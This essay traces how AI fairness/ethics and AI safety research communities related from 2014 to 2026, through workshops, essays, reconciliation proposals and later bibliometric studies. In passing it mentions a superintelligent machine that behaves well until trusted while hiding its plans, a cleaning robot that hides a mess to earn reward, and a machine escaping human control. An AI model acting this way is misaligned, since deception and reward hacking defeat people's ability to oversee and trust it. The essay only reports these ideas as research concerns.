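Safety researchers also used FAT/ML's format. In 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, a guest at both of the institute's conferences, helped run the Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshops at ICML and NIPS, which had open calls for papers and covered systems that fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru later suspected a similar cause for errors in face analysis software. The institute's beach venues and guest lists came from its aim of winning over prominent people, and from donors who could pay for it, rather than from any requirement of safety work.

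The institute's agenda included law from the start, but not discrimination. The programme for the law session in Puerto Rico included the question of who would be liable for accidents involving driverless cars, and suggested that a manufacturer that halved road deaths would get "16000 lawsuits" instead of thank-you notes. It also mentioned military and financial systems. Two years later, the question for the equivalent session at Asilomar included how to make algorithms "more fair". ProPublica's story and the White House workshops came between the two events and may have influenced the change.

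The guests had changed as well. Crawford sat on the AI and law panel, and Anthony Romero, the head of the ACLU, sat on the policy panel. Meredith Whittaker, who had led the White House's New York workshop with Crawford, also attended. They were still a small minority of the roughly 160 guests, and law and policy came on the last morning of the programme.

Many participants at Asilomar worried that machine learning systems could not give reasons for their decisions. Alexander illustrated this with one of FAT/ML's standard examples, a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody can find out. Alexander then applied the problem to a superintelligent machine, which might behave well until people trusted it with power, while nobody could see what it was planning. A fairness researcher would have asked instead whether parole decisions were equally accurate for black and white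 prisoners.

The two communities differed on how much evidence a danger needed before it deserved attention. Guests at Asilomar agreed to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI and to plan for risks in proportion to their expected impact, so an unproven danger could take priority if it was large enough. The FAT* organisers' 2019 rule against purely hypothetical problems left little room for such a danger, and would have done so even if the two communities had shared venues, reviewers and funders.

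## What participants said about the two groups, 2015–2018

A few people wrote at the time about how researchers studying AI's present harms and those studying its future dangers regarded each other. Most of them worked on long-term safety or at institutes that studied it. FAT/ML's organisers wrote almost nothing on the subject, so these accounts mainly give one side's view. The usual labels for the two groups were "near-term" and "long-term", not "AI ethics" and "AI safety".

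### A shared symposium, December 2015

When NIPS returned to Montreal in 2015, a year after the first FAT/ML workshop, members of the Future of Life Institute helped to organise a symposium on the social effects of machine learning. Krakovna (2015), one of the organisers, described it in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. The symposium had three panels, on near-term effects, when machines might reach general intelligence, and research priorities. The speakers included the fairness theorist Cynthia Dwork and Shane Legg of DeepMind, who recommended research on containing and interrupting advanced systems.

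Andrew Ng of the Chinese internet company Baidu had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Montreal he used Alpha Centauri instead of Mars. Ng argued that even the best forecasters can't predict anything five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that someone who can't predict what happens after five years can't rule out general AI in 20. Ng also said that somebody should be working on long-term safety, though the work did not appeal to him.

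The speakers also disagreed about interpretability, or how far people can understand a model's workings. Yann LeCun of Facebook thought its main benefit was to make systems more robust, which other methods would achieve anyway. Percy Liang thought researchers owed the rest of the world an explanation of what their systems were doing. Dwork wanted a clearer definition before anyone drew conclusions. The question did not divide fairness researchers from safety researchers. FAT/ML had been asking for interpretable classifiers since 2014, and Krakovna, a safety researcher, was also working on interpretability.

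### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", June 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to make safety a subject for ordinary machine learning experiments. They thought extreme scenarios about superintelligence were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. They wrote instead about accidents, which they defined as harmful and unexpected results from a system whose designer had a particular task in mind.

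"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five kinds of accident with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess because its makers reward it for seeing no mess. It can't ask about every object it finds, so it may throw away somebody's phone. While experimenting with ways to mop, it may push a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

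"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions fairness briefly in two places. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but said they would discuss "another class of problem". Near the end, they listed six "Related Problems in Safety", including fairness and transparency. The fairness entry was a one-line question about how to stop machine learning systems from discriminating, with six references. Amodei and colleagues called research on all six topics urgent and expected it to intersect with their own.

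Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident covers more of the fairness literature than this division suggests. The hypothetical firm that trained a classifier on its managers' decisions wanted good workers but got a rule that favoured one postcode, which is clearly an accident. Evolv's use of commuting distance to predict which employees would quit was not an accident, because the factor worked as the company intended. COMPAS's unequal false positive rates were not simply an accident either, since part of the inequality follows from the standard of fairness that its maker defended. Amodei and colleagues grouped fairness problems that are design errors with those that are disputes about what a system should do when it works, and left both to other people.

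### Crawford's essay, June 2016

In the same month, Kate Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She was a principal researcher at Microsoft and was helping to run the White House workshops on AI. Her essay began with Elon Musk's and Nick Bostrom's warnings about machines smarter than humans, which had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this worry a "distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

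Her examples came from systems in use. In the extract from the New York Times essay that one blog reposted, she cited Google's photo app, which had labelled black people as gorillas, and Nikon cameras, which had wrongly detected Asian people as blinking. She described such errors as "fundamentally a data problem", because a system that learns from photographs of mostly white people will have more trouble recognising other faces. Her most serious example was ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, published a month earlier.

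Boing Boing quoted the end of the essay, where Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". She wrote that an artificial predator was perhaps the biggest threat for them, but that people who already faced bias had other threats to deal with.

Crawford was right about the money, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million the year before. Whether worry about superintelligence was a distraction depends on where the money and attention would otherwise have gone. Musk donated because he feared future AI, and there is little reason to think he would have funded studies of hiring software instead. The argument is stronger for newspaper coverage, because an editor who runs one story about AI may not run a second. The remark about affluent white men explains why a group might overlook discrimination, but it does not show that superintelligence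 is harmless. If a machine killed everyone, the dead would include the people Crawford was writing about.

### The argument after the White House workshops

Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four of the White House workshops. In a podcast published in August 2016, Conn recalled that researchers had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, and had then described their work in terms of control, transparency and bias (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). Conn thought more advanced systems would raise the same issues.

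The guests were Amodei and Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Amodei said that the failure of Google's photo software had reinforced his interest in safety. He used the failure to explain the robot's fifth problem, in which a system receives data unlike the data it learned from. He said the software had learned from too few photos of people with darker skin and should have detected that the input was unfamiliar. Crawford had used the same failure to argue that superintelligence was a distraction.

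Two months after Crawford's essay, Amodei said he was also interested in fairness and had not met anyone who thought only one of these problems deserved attention. He was describing conversations with machine learning colleagues, who were probably more polite in person than critics were in print. He called his disagreement with the long-term safety community tactical. He was glad that someone was thinking about extreme scenarios, but he wanted problems he could test on real systems, because a failed experiment would show him what to try next.

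Amodei said that Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and vocal sceptic about long-term risks, had praised "Concrete Problems". That September, Etzioni argued in MIT Technology Review that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, replied in November that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it would come soon. Their public dispute, as direct as any in these years, was about superintelligence rather than discrimination.

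Crawford made the argument again in October, this time with Ryan Calo. *Nature* summarised their article as a claim that fears about future AI "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". But the White House workshops, which Crawford and Calo had helped to organise, gave those fears little attention, so superintelligence did not displace discrimination as a topic there. Baum, who attended one, also noticed the emphasis on short-term questions, and the government's report advised that long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy.

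*There is a blind spot in AI research* opens with the complaint that hospitals and courts already used autonomous systems, but researchers had no agreed method for assessing how such systems affect people over time. This complaint does not depend on the distraction argument, since a laboratory could stop discussing superintelligence and still not study these effects. Crawford and Calo proposed "social-systems" analysis, which would study a technology in its social, cultural and political setting. Researchers could examine, for example, whether an app that checks if patients take their medicine changes how they and their doctors treat each other, or whether forecasts based on past crime data lead to too much policing of marginalised neighbourhoods.

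Neither writer avoided the other group, and both spoke at Asilomar three months after the article appeared.

### Krakovna's reports, 2016 and 2017

In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, written that December, Krakovna (2016) was pleased to find so much about safety at the conference. She wrote that a workshop on interpretable models and a symposium on machine learning and the law had dealt with "near-term AI safety issues". She counted these subjects as part of her own field, though fairness researchers might have called them accountability and transparency.

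Her reading list was narrower, since all six NIPS papers she went on to describe concerned long-term safety. Most were about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their behavior, and another was about whether a robot should let people switch it off. She wished for more variety within long-term safety.

In October 2017 Krakovna spoke at a symposium on AI and society in Tokyo. In *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium* (2017), she reported that most people there were more interested in what she now called "near-term AI ethics concerns", though they were curious about long-term problems. Her panel discussed whether the long-term problems were a distraction, and she said they were not, because both kinds were important. The panel also discussed how much of the safety work on current systems would carry over to advanced ones. She thought that general insights were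 more likely to carry over than details.

### "The Trouble with Bias", December 2017

Crawford gave a keynote on bias at NIPS three years after FAT/ML had one side room there. The conference drew nearly 8,000 researchers to Long Beach, California. WIRED described the talk as an ethical wake-up call and noted that it contained hardly any equations. The AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded and which studies the social effects of AI, reposted the article.

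*NIPS 2017 Notes*, by David Abel, a doctoral student at Brown University, records Crawford's distinction between two kinds of harm (Abel, 2017). A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds something from a person, such as a job, a loan or release from jail. It happens at a definite moment, and researchers can count how often it happens to each group. A harm of representation occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. It takes effect slowly, and nobody has a good formula for it.

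Crawford said that researchers had concentrated on allocation and were missing representation. In one example, Google Translate turned a pair of Turkish sentences into "She is a nurse" and "He is a doctor", although Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". No one lost a job because of that translation, so an audit comparing hiring rates would not reveal a problem. Neither would any of the four definitions of fairness that researchers had been arguing over, because all four compare decisions about people.

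She had also become more doubtful about technical remedies. In 2016 she had called the errors in photo software a data problem, but now she said that people who treat bias as purely technical are already overlooking much of the issue. Her example was records of about 4.5 million police stops, in which 83% of the people stopped were black or Hispanic. A bigger dataset of the same kind would only record more of the officers' choices. She wanted researchers to test systems for unfairness, take other disciplines seriously, and think harder about the ethics of sorting people into categories. She also asked whether there were things they should not build, such as software for screening people at the border.

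Abel recorded no mention of superintelligence. He listed the keynote among his four highlights of the week, and his notes also cover talks on safely interrupting a learning machine and coping with a badly specified reward. For him, at least, the two subjects belonged at the same conference and did not compete.

Krakovna praised the keynote in her report on NIPS 2017 and called near-term safety mainstream. That same week, Moritz Hardt, a co-founder of FAT/ML, gave a talk titled *Safety beyond Security: Societal Challenges for Machine Learning* at a computer security workshop (Hardt 2017). The title suggests, though only weakly, that he did not think the word "safety" applied only to worries about superintelligence.

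### Competition and overlap, 2018–2019

On 29 January 2018, a few weeks before the first FAT* conference, Krakovna (2018) published *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, which addressed the argument that longer-term safety work distracts from real problems. She wrote that she often heard this argument from machine learning researchers and in the media. The supposedly real problem could be algorithmic bias, unemployment, interpretability or privacy. She disliked the competitive attitude and asked which resources the two kinds of work might be competing for, beginning with media attention. Her post is good evidence that people said such things more often than they published them. She did not attribute the argument to fairness researchers in particular.

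In early 2018 the Future of Life Institute published *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. The introduction listed "AI safety issues" ranging from privacy and algorithmic bias to existential risk. The article also noted that money and researchers were scarce, so the field had to set priorities. Bias counted as a safety issue, but not necessarily one with equal priority.

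The NIPS workshop on ethical, social and governance issues later that year shows a different division, in which FAT/ML and a second workshop shared out fairness and related subjects. Its organisers called it a complement to FAT/ML. They planned to discuss how measures of fairness relate to one another and to moral philosophy, which tools might reduce bias, and how companies were responding to the GDPR, the European data protection law that took effect that May. Long-term safety was not part of this division, and the organisers' description does not mention superintelligence, existential risk or the control of advanced machines.

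In 2019, safety researchers tried to bring fairness researchers into their own workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. In their description, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the organisers named fairness and value alignment among the areas they hoped to bring together. Krakovna (2019) wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the main goals was to unite near-term and long-term safety researchers. The organisers sorted the work into three areas and put fairness under "specification" (defining what a system is for), along with reward hacking and side effects.

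The invitation was friendly, and it makes sense for the hiring firm that asked for the wrong thing. But it treats fairness as something a designer can write into a system's objective. Selbst and colleagues had objected to that idea a few months earlier, arguing that fairness is a property of courts and workplaces rather than of the software they use. A researcher who agreed with them could have accepted the invitation while rejecting the category.

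### Baum's case for reconciliation

In October 2016, Baum answered Crawford in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that some work would help with both kinds of threat (Baum 2016). In both, a machine could do damage while pursuing some other goal. A military drone should not kill civilians while attacking terrorists, and a superintelligent stock trader should not attack people while making money.

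In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared online in 2017, Baum (2018) divided AI experts into "presentists", who wanted attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it on AI that might transform the world. He described the debate between them as sometimes bitter.

According to Baum, some futurists simply want to build a machine with general intelligence. Others argue from ethics that if all lives count equally, and far more people may live in the future than live now, then anything that could change the whole course of civilisation matters more than almost any present problem. Baum admitted that this could seem harsh, and he thought it ironic that the belief in equality behind opposition to racial bias could also lead someone to set racial bias aside. That conclusion holds only if present discrimination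 has little effect on the distant future, which Baum suggested was possible but did not try to show.

Baum quoted Crawford's essay as representative of the presentists, but his other examples, Ng and Etzioni, had different objections. Ng thought the future too uncertain to work on usefully, while Crawford thought that software was already hurting people. Baum's definition of a presentist also includes an engineer who only wants a more accurate speech recogniser and has no interest in discrimination or extinction.

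Baum proposed replacing this division with one between an "intellectualist" faction, which develops AI for its own sake, and a "societalist" faction, which develops it for the benefit of society. Crawford and Bostrom would then be on the same side. He suggested that the societalists could persuade more researchers to care about social effects, do technical research that applies to any AI, and help governments hire people who understand it. He cited "Concrete Problems" as an example of the technical research.

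Baum ended by rewriting Crawford's opening. In his version, the distraction is celebrating AI as an intellectual triumph, and superintelligence is now last in a list of social problems. He kept her point about inequality at work and in the courts but cut her sentence on sexism and racism in algorithms and her complaint about who was getting the money. Baum hoped that some researchers who began with near-term effects would come to care about future generations, and called this a win for both sides. A fairness researcher might have seen it as recruitment. But his practical point was sound, because neither group could achieve much with colleagues who thought social effects were someone else's responsibility.

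### What "near-term" and "long-term" mixed together

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge, described two "seemingly separate" communities of researchers. They kept the two labels but considered it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that people worried about the distant future should follow present-day work, because policies and collaborations formed now could affect later outcomes, and that people worried about the present could benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

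In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence questioned the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They found that writers used the terms inconsistently, sometimes within one definition. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by timing, as those society faces today, but long-term issues mainly by how advanced the AI is.

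They separated four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each question has a range of answers. The table applies the questions to three cases, the second of which comes from a question they raised.

| | COMPAS's error rates | Lasting inequality caused by today's scoring systems | A machine that escapes human control |
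|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current | Much more advanced |
| Timing of effects | Immediate | Decades or longer | Unknown, perhaps lasting for ever |
| Certainty | Measured | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Extremity | Serious for the defendants | Possibly a whole society | Possibly everyone |

The middle case fits neither label. It concerns existing software, so a long-term safety researcher may pass over it, but it is too speculative for an audit. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two labels had led researchers to neglect questions like this, and they saw their own work as close to these questions. The case also bears on Baum's remark about racial bias, because if present injustices can become irreversible, someone who cares only about the distant future has a reason to study them.

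They also used the labels to explain why people argued past each other. In their view, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. They did not really disagree about dates, since Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence coming soon. Other disagreements were moral, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future people, or whether the worst off should be helped first. Someone who would help the worst off first may choose to work on discrimination regardless of the odds of a catastrophe.

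Clearer terms would not settle such disagreements, and Prunkl and Whittlestone did not claim they would. In their analysis, the most extreme effects tend to be uncertain, and the best-understood ones tend to be less extreme. Researchers with limited time and foundations with limited money still have to weigh how extreme an effect is against how well it is understood.

### Open conflict, polite distance and hindsight

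There was some open conflict between the two groups, but not much. On the fairness side, it consists mainly of Crawford's essay and her article with Calo, both from 2016. Ng and Etzioni made similar complaints, but as AI researchers who doubted that superintelligence was worth worrying about yet. On the other side, Prunkl and Whittlestone cited books by Bostrom and Max Tegmark for the view that long-term problems matter far more than near-term ones. This view gives fairness research a low priority but doesn't attack it. Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote of "hostility" between the camps, but they and Baum were proposing a reconciliation, which gave them a reason to emphasise the quarrel. Krakovna's experience suggests that there was more hostility in conversation than in print.

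Polite distance was much more common. Amodei and colleagues gave fairness research one sentence of praise, and Krakovna welcomed it as safety research but then recommended other papers. The FAT/ML organisers left the other group's concerns out of their calls. All the proposals to bring the groups together came from people at institutes that studied AI's long-term future, which suggests that fairness researchers felt less need for an alliance. By 2017 they were giving keynotes at large conferences, and governments were interested in their subject.

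Much of the idea of two rival camps called "AI ethics" and "AI safety" comes from hindsight. The Future of Life Institute included algorithmic bias in AI safety in 2018. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone used "AI ethics and society" for the entire field, including the Oxford institute best known for its work on extinction. Each name could still cover both groups. Bo and colleagues' history of the field described them as "divisive" camps in 2026.

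Later accounts also tend to be more heated. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarised Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper a few months after it appeared and called the split "a sore and contentious point". *Bridging the gap*, also later, was more cautious and wrote of an "alleged 'gulf'". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five kinds of accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with failures of real systems and looked for aspects of those failures that the original categories did not cover. It criticised how safety researchers classify harm but did not demand that they work on something else.

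The open anger on record dates from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sætra and a co-author wrote that year that some members of the AI ethics community were "outraged" by the attention given to existential risk. The critics they named included Timnit Gebru, co-author of "Gender Shades", and Meredith Whittaker, who had been a guest of the Future of Life Institute at Asilomar in January 2017.

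## Measurements of the distance between the two literatures

From 2022 on, several groups of researchers tried to measure how far apart the two communities were by comparing papers' topics, their co-authorship and whether they discussed the other field. All of the groups found some separation, but their best-known figures are weaker evidence than they appear, and none of the comparisons covers the years of the first FAT/ML workshops.

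### What fairness researchers wrote about and cited

For *Four Years of FAccT*, Benjamin Laufer and colleagues collected all 224 papers and abstracts that the conference published from 2018 to 2021. Two of the researchers read the texts and labelled each by topic, allowing more than one label per text. They labelled 69% of the texts with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability.

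A fourth main label, "long-term impact", was added after a fifth of the papers had been read, and was eventually applied to 17% of the papers. Its five subtopics, which had little to do with long-term AI safety, were feedback loops, people adapting their behaviour to a system, repeated decisions, political polarisation, and disinformation.

They also took the FAccT papers, along with every paper that cited one or was cited by one, and used software to find clusters of papers that cited each other unusually often. One of the largest clusters was about fairness in machine learning. Others covered explainability, bias in image recognition, privacy and racial disparities, and one large mixed cluster covered social science, ethics and accountability. None of the ten largest was about controlling advanced AI.

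If fairness and safety researchers had cited each other often, a safety cluster would probably have appeared. Some safety papers could still have been in smaller clusters or in the explainability cluster. Also, one of the two citation databases had no FAccT papers from 2021, and the other lacked many links between papers.

A separate analysis of the papers' wording found that machine learning and fairness were the dominant topics throughout. Law, social science and ethics became more prominent over time, and accountability did so every year.

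The survey for *Four Years of FAccT* went to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom only 60 replied. Safety was one of 19 suggestions for further values the conference should address. The sharp divide that respondents described was within FAccT, between technical researchers, social scientists and activists. One respondent distinguished people content with incremental progress from those "who believe the only meaningful progress will be revolutionary".

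*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) covers the same four years but adds AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that also began in 2018. It rates how far papers dealt with disparities between groups of people. The share that did not deal with them at all fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021. Almost all of this change was at AIES, where the share fell from 70% to 34%. At FAccT it rose from 12% (two papers) to 22%. The two conferences started out quite differently, although later studies combine them to represent AI ethics.

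### Who wrote papers together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship because writing a paper together usually takes months, whereas a citation can be a passing mention. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, FAccT and AIES. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

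The second filter was necessary because, in a test, the safety keywords alone wrongly accepted 41% of unrelated papers and the ethics keywords 56%. The language model did better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and each agreed with more than 90%.

The keywords also determined a paper's field. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 9.5% with both as mixed. Authors were classified in the same way, based on their papers. But the safety list included "interpretability" and "explainability", and FAT/ML had asked for interpretable classifiers since 2014. A paper on how to explain a refused loan could therefore count as safety research.

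The main result is that 83.1% of co-author links joined two people in the same field, a measure of homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both of its parts because a link between the fields lowers both the safety figure and the ethics figure but counts only once in the total. For every 100 links between the fields, the two percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a field.

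This calculation has no category for mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The network included only people with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller must either have left mixed authors out or assigned each to one field. The second is more likely, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written one of these papers together. Under Roytburg and Miller's definitions, the paper's keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller have since published their code, so other researchers can check.

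The figure does not support the statement that over four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one field. It does show a preference for co-authors in the same field, since only about half of the co-author links would have been within a field if the same people had chosen co-authors regardless of field.

However, part of that preference comes from the method. Three students who write two fairness papers together, and nothing else, are automatically counted as three ethics researchers linked to one another. Roytburg and Miller estimated what chance would produce by shuffling the labels among the authors. Shuffling removes this effect from the chance estimate but not from the real figure, which makes the difference look larger.

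Another measure of distance is the number of steps between two people in the co-authorship network. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are two steps apart. Of all pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled. The two fields were slightly harder to connect than expected by chance.

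| Share of pairs connected | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers had few connections to one another, perhaps because lawyers and social scientists often write alone or publish in journals that the study did not cover. Within seven steps, the difference between pairs from different fields and the average pair from the same field was no longer statistically significant.

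### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of these chains.

Most networks have hubs, so relying on a few authors does not by itself make the connection between the two literatures unusually fragile. Most journeys between small airports likewise go through a few large ones, whichever two regions they connect. Shuffling the labels tests for this by keeping every link in place but dividing the authors into two arbitrary groups. The top 5% were then on 86.4% of the chains, 1.7 percentage points less than with the real labels. Only that small but statistically significant difference is specific to the division between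 safety and ethics.

The same applies to the experiment in which they removed the best-connected people. After 200 were removed, the share of chains that ran through the top 5% fell to 50.8%, compared with 47.5% when the labels were shuffled. Losing its most active members would damage almost any research network, and these figures do not show that links between safety and ethics are unusually fragile.

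In a separate mistake, the abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table behind the claim counts authors. Roytburg and Miller left the error in the version published in July 2026.

There are also divisions within safety research. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post on co-authorship in 200 hand-picked safety papers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated less with outsiders than universities and non-profits did. The distance between safety and ethics is therefore easier to interpret when compared with similar measurements between groups within each field, such as company and university researchers.

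### Whether papers discuss the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, to see whether researchers engaged with the other field's ideas even without co-authoring papers. The ethics sample included everything published at FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no comparable conference, so they combined papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), with papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

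Each paper received a score for engagement, meaning how directly it takes up the tensions between the fields, and a score for integration, meaning how far it brings together the concerns of both. The combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
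| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | About 96% | About 95% |

A paper in the confrontation mode rejects how the other field frames the problem. For example, some ethics papers argue that the focus on existential threats obscures harm that AI is already causing. A coexistence paper mentions both sets of concerns but does not address the disagreements between them. A bridging paper may use a safety technique for training a model on human preferences, and then ask whose preferences the model should learn.

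The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 26 ethics papers and about six safety papers were. The anger of 2023 was therefore hardly present in the research literature, though the study did not cover blog posts and social media, where exchanges are often angrier.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper that proposes a new way to equalise false positive rates has no particular reason to mention machines that escape human control. To interpret the 95.4%, a reader would need to know how often papers in two other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, engage with each other.

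About 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers mentioned the other field at least once, but few engaged with it beyond that.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a language model, read the papers, in full where possible, and scored them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 of the disengaged ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

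The human scorers then read the model's reasons wherever it had disagreed with them, and changed their scores if they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are no longer an independent check because the scorers had seen the model's reasons.

The check also provides little evidence about how many papers the model wrongly classified as disengaged. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out an error rate of 3% among the almost 3,400 papers in that mode. At that rate, about 100 papers would be in the wrong mode, which is a large number compared with the 163 in the three rare modes. Disengagement would still be by far the most common mode, but the small percentages for the others could change considerably.

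Papers that engaged with the other literature often dealt with human values. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discussed moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with technical work on making systems robust, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers did.

Both fields also tried to explain what models do and to address weak benchmarks and poor governance, but few papers treated these as shared problems. Ethics researchers studied explanations that a person could use to challenge a decision, while safety researchers more often wanted to understand a model's inner workings to monitor or control it.

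### What researchers in both fields said in 2026

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them to learn why so few studies of AI's risks involve human participants. The answers are also relevant to the distance between the fields. The study grouped researchers by approach instead of by field, as technical (32), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) or normative (10). The normative group would include philosophers.

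Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one research area. The groups largely agreed on how serious each of four risks was. They rated biased decisions and human extinction as the two greatest risks, and biased decisions as the more imminent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of two camps that each dismiss the other's main fear.

The researchers differed more in how they worked. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. They also saw less advantage than sociotechnical researchers in studying people directly, for example by testing a safeguard on users instead of building an automated benchmark. One interviewee thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers.

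Money and careers also played a part, and can keep researchers apart even when they agree about the risks. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another could not run a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI after losing a grant. A theoretical researcher avoided studies with participants because they feared colleagues would dismiss such work as "'woman' research".

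Most participants came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists partly to bring the two fields together. Its attendees are probably more open to the other field than most, so the agreement on risks may not hold elsewhere. Even so, one interviewee said that the conference's attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year", and another said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

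### Why these studies cannot date the split

The co-authorship data begin in 2020 and the FAccT and AIES papers in 2018, when fairness researchers already had their own conference. A study that starts then can show that the fields were separate, and perhaps whether they have since moved closer, but not whether they had ever been together. The expert survey does not help much either, because participants had been in the field for an average of 4.4 years, so most arrived after 2018.

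*AI Safety for Everyone* covers earlier years and found that safety publications had been growing since 2016, the year "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. But it reviewed only the safety literature, and the growth it found does not show whether safety researchers were moving away from fairness and accountability research.

All the comparisons sorted papers into fields before measuring the distance between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed every FAccT paper as ethics, including any by safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller took their keywords from recent surveys, which reflect how people divided the subject after the split. Either method, if applied to 2014, would impose a later division on people who may not have recognised it. In 2016, for instance, Krakovna still counted a symposium on machine learning and the law as near-term safety work.

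### How researchers could date it

A study that dated the split would have to start with the events of 2014 to 2018 and the people who took part in them. It could have five steps:

1. List the organisers, speakers, reviewers and authors at each event, including the FAT/ML workshops, the Future of Life Institute's conferences, the Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshops and the first FAT* conference. For the institute's conferences, the guest lists would have to serve.
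2. Collect everything these people published from about 2010 to 2020. Someone would have to add the FAT/ML papers by hand, since many databases leave out non-archival work.
3. Draw a separate network of co-authors and citations for each year, and let software find the groups from the links alone. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, grouped papers by their citations in this way.
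4. Measure the distance between fairness and safety researchers each year, and compare it with the distance between other pairs of subjects that had workshops at the same conferences.
5. Interview people who attended both kinds of event, such as Ryan Calo, about whom they met there and why they did or did not work together.

The fourth step matters because most specialists have little contact with people in other specialties. Suppose that 2% of the speakers at a fairness workshop also spoke at a safety workshop. That would suggest a split if other pairs of workshops at NIPS typically shared 10% of their speakers, but not if they shared 1%.

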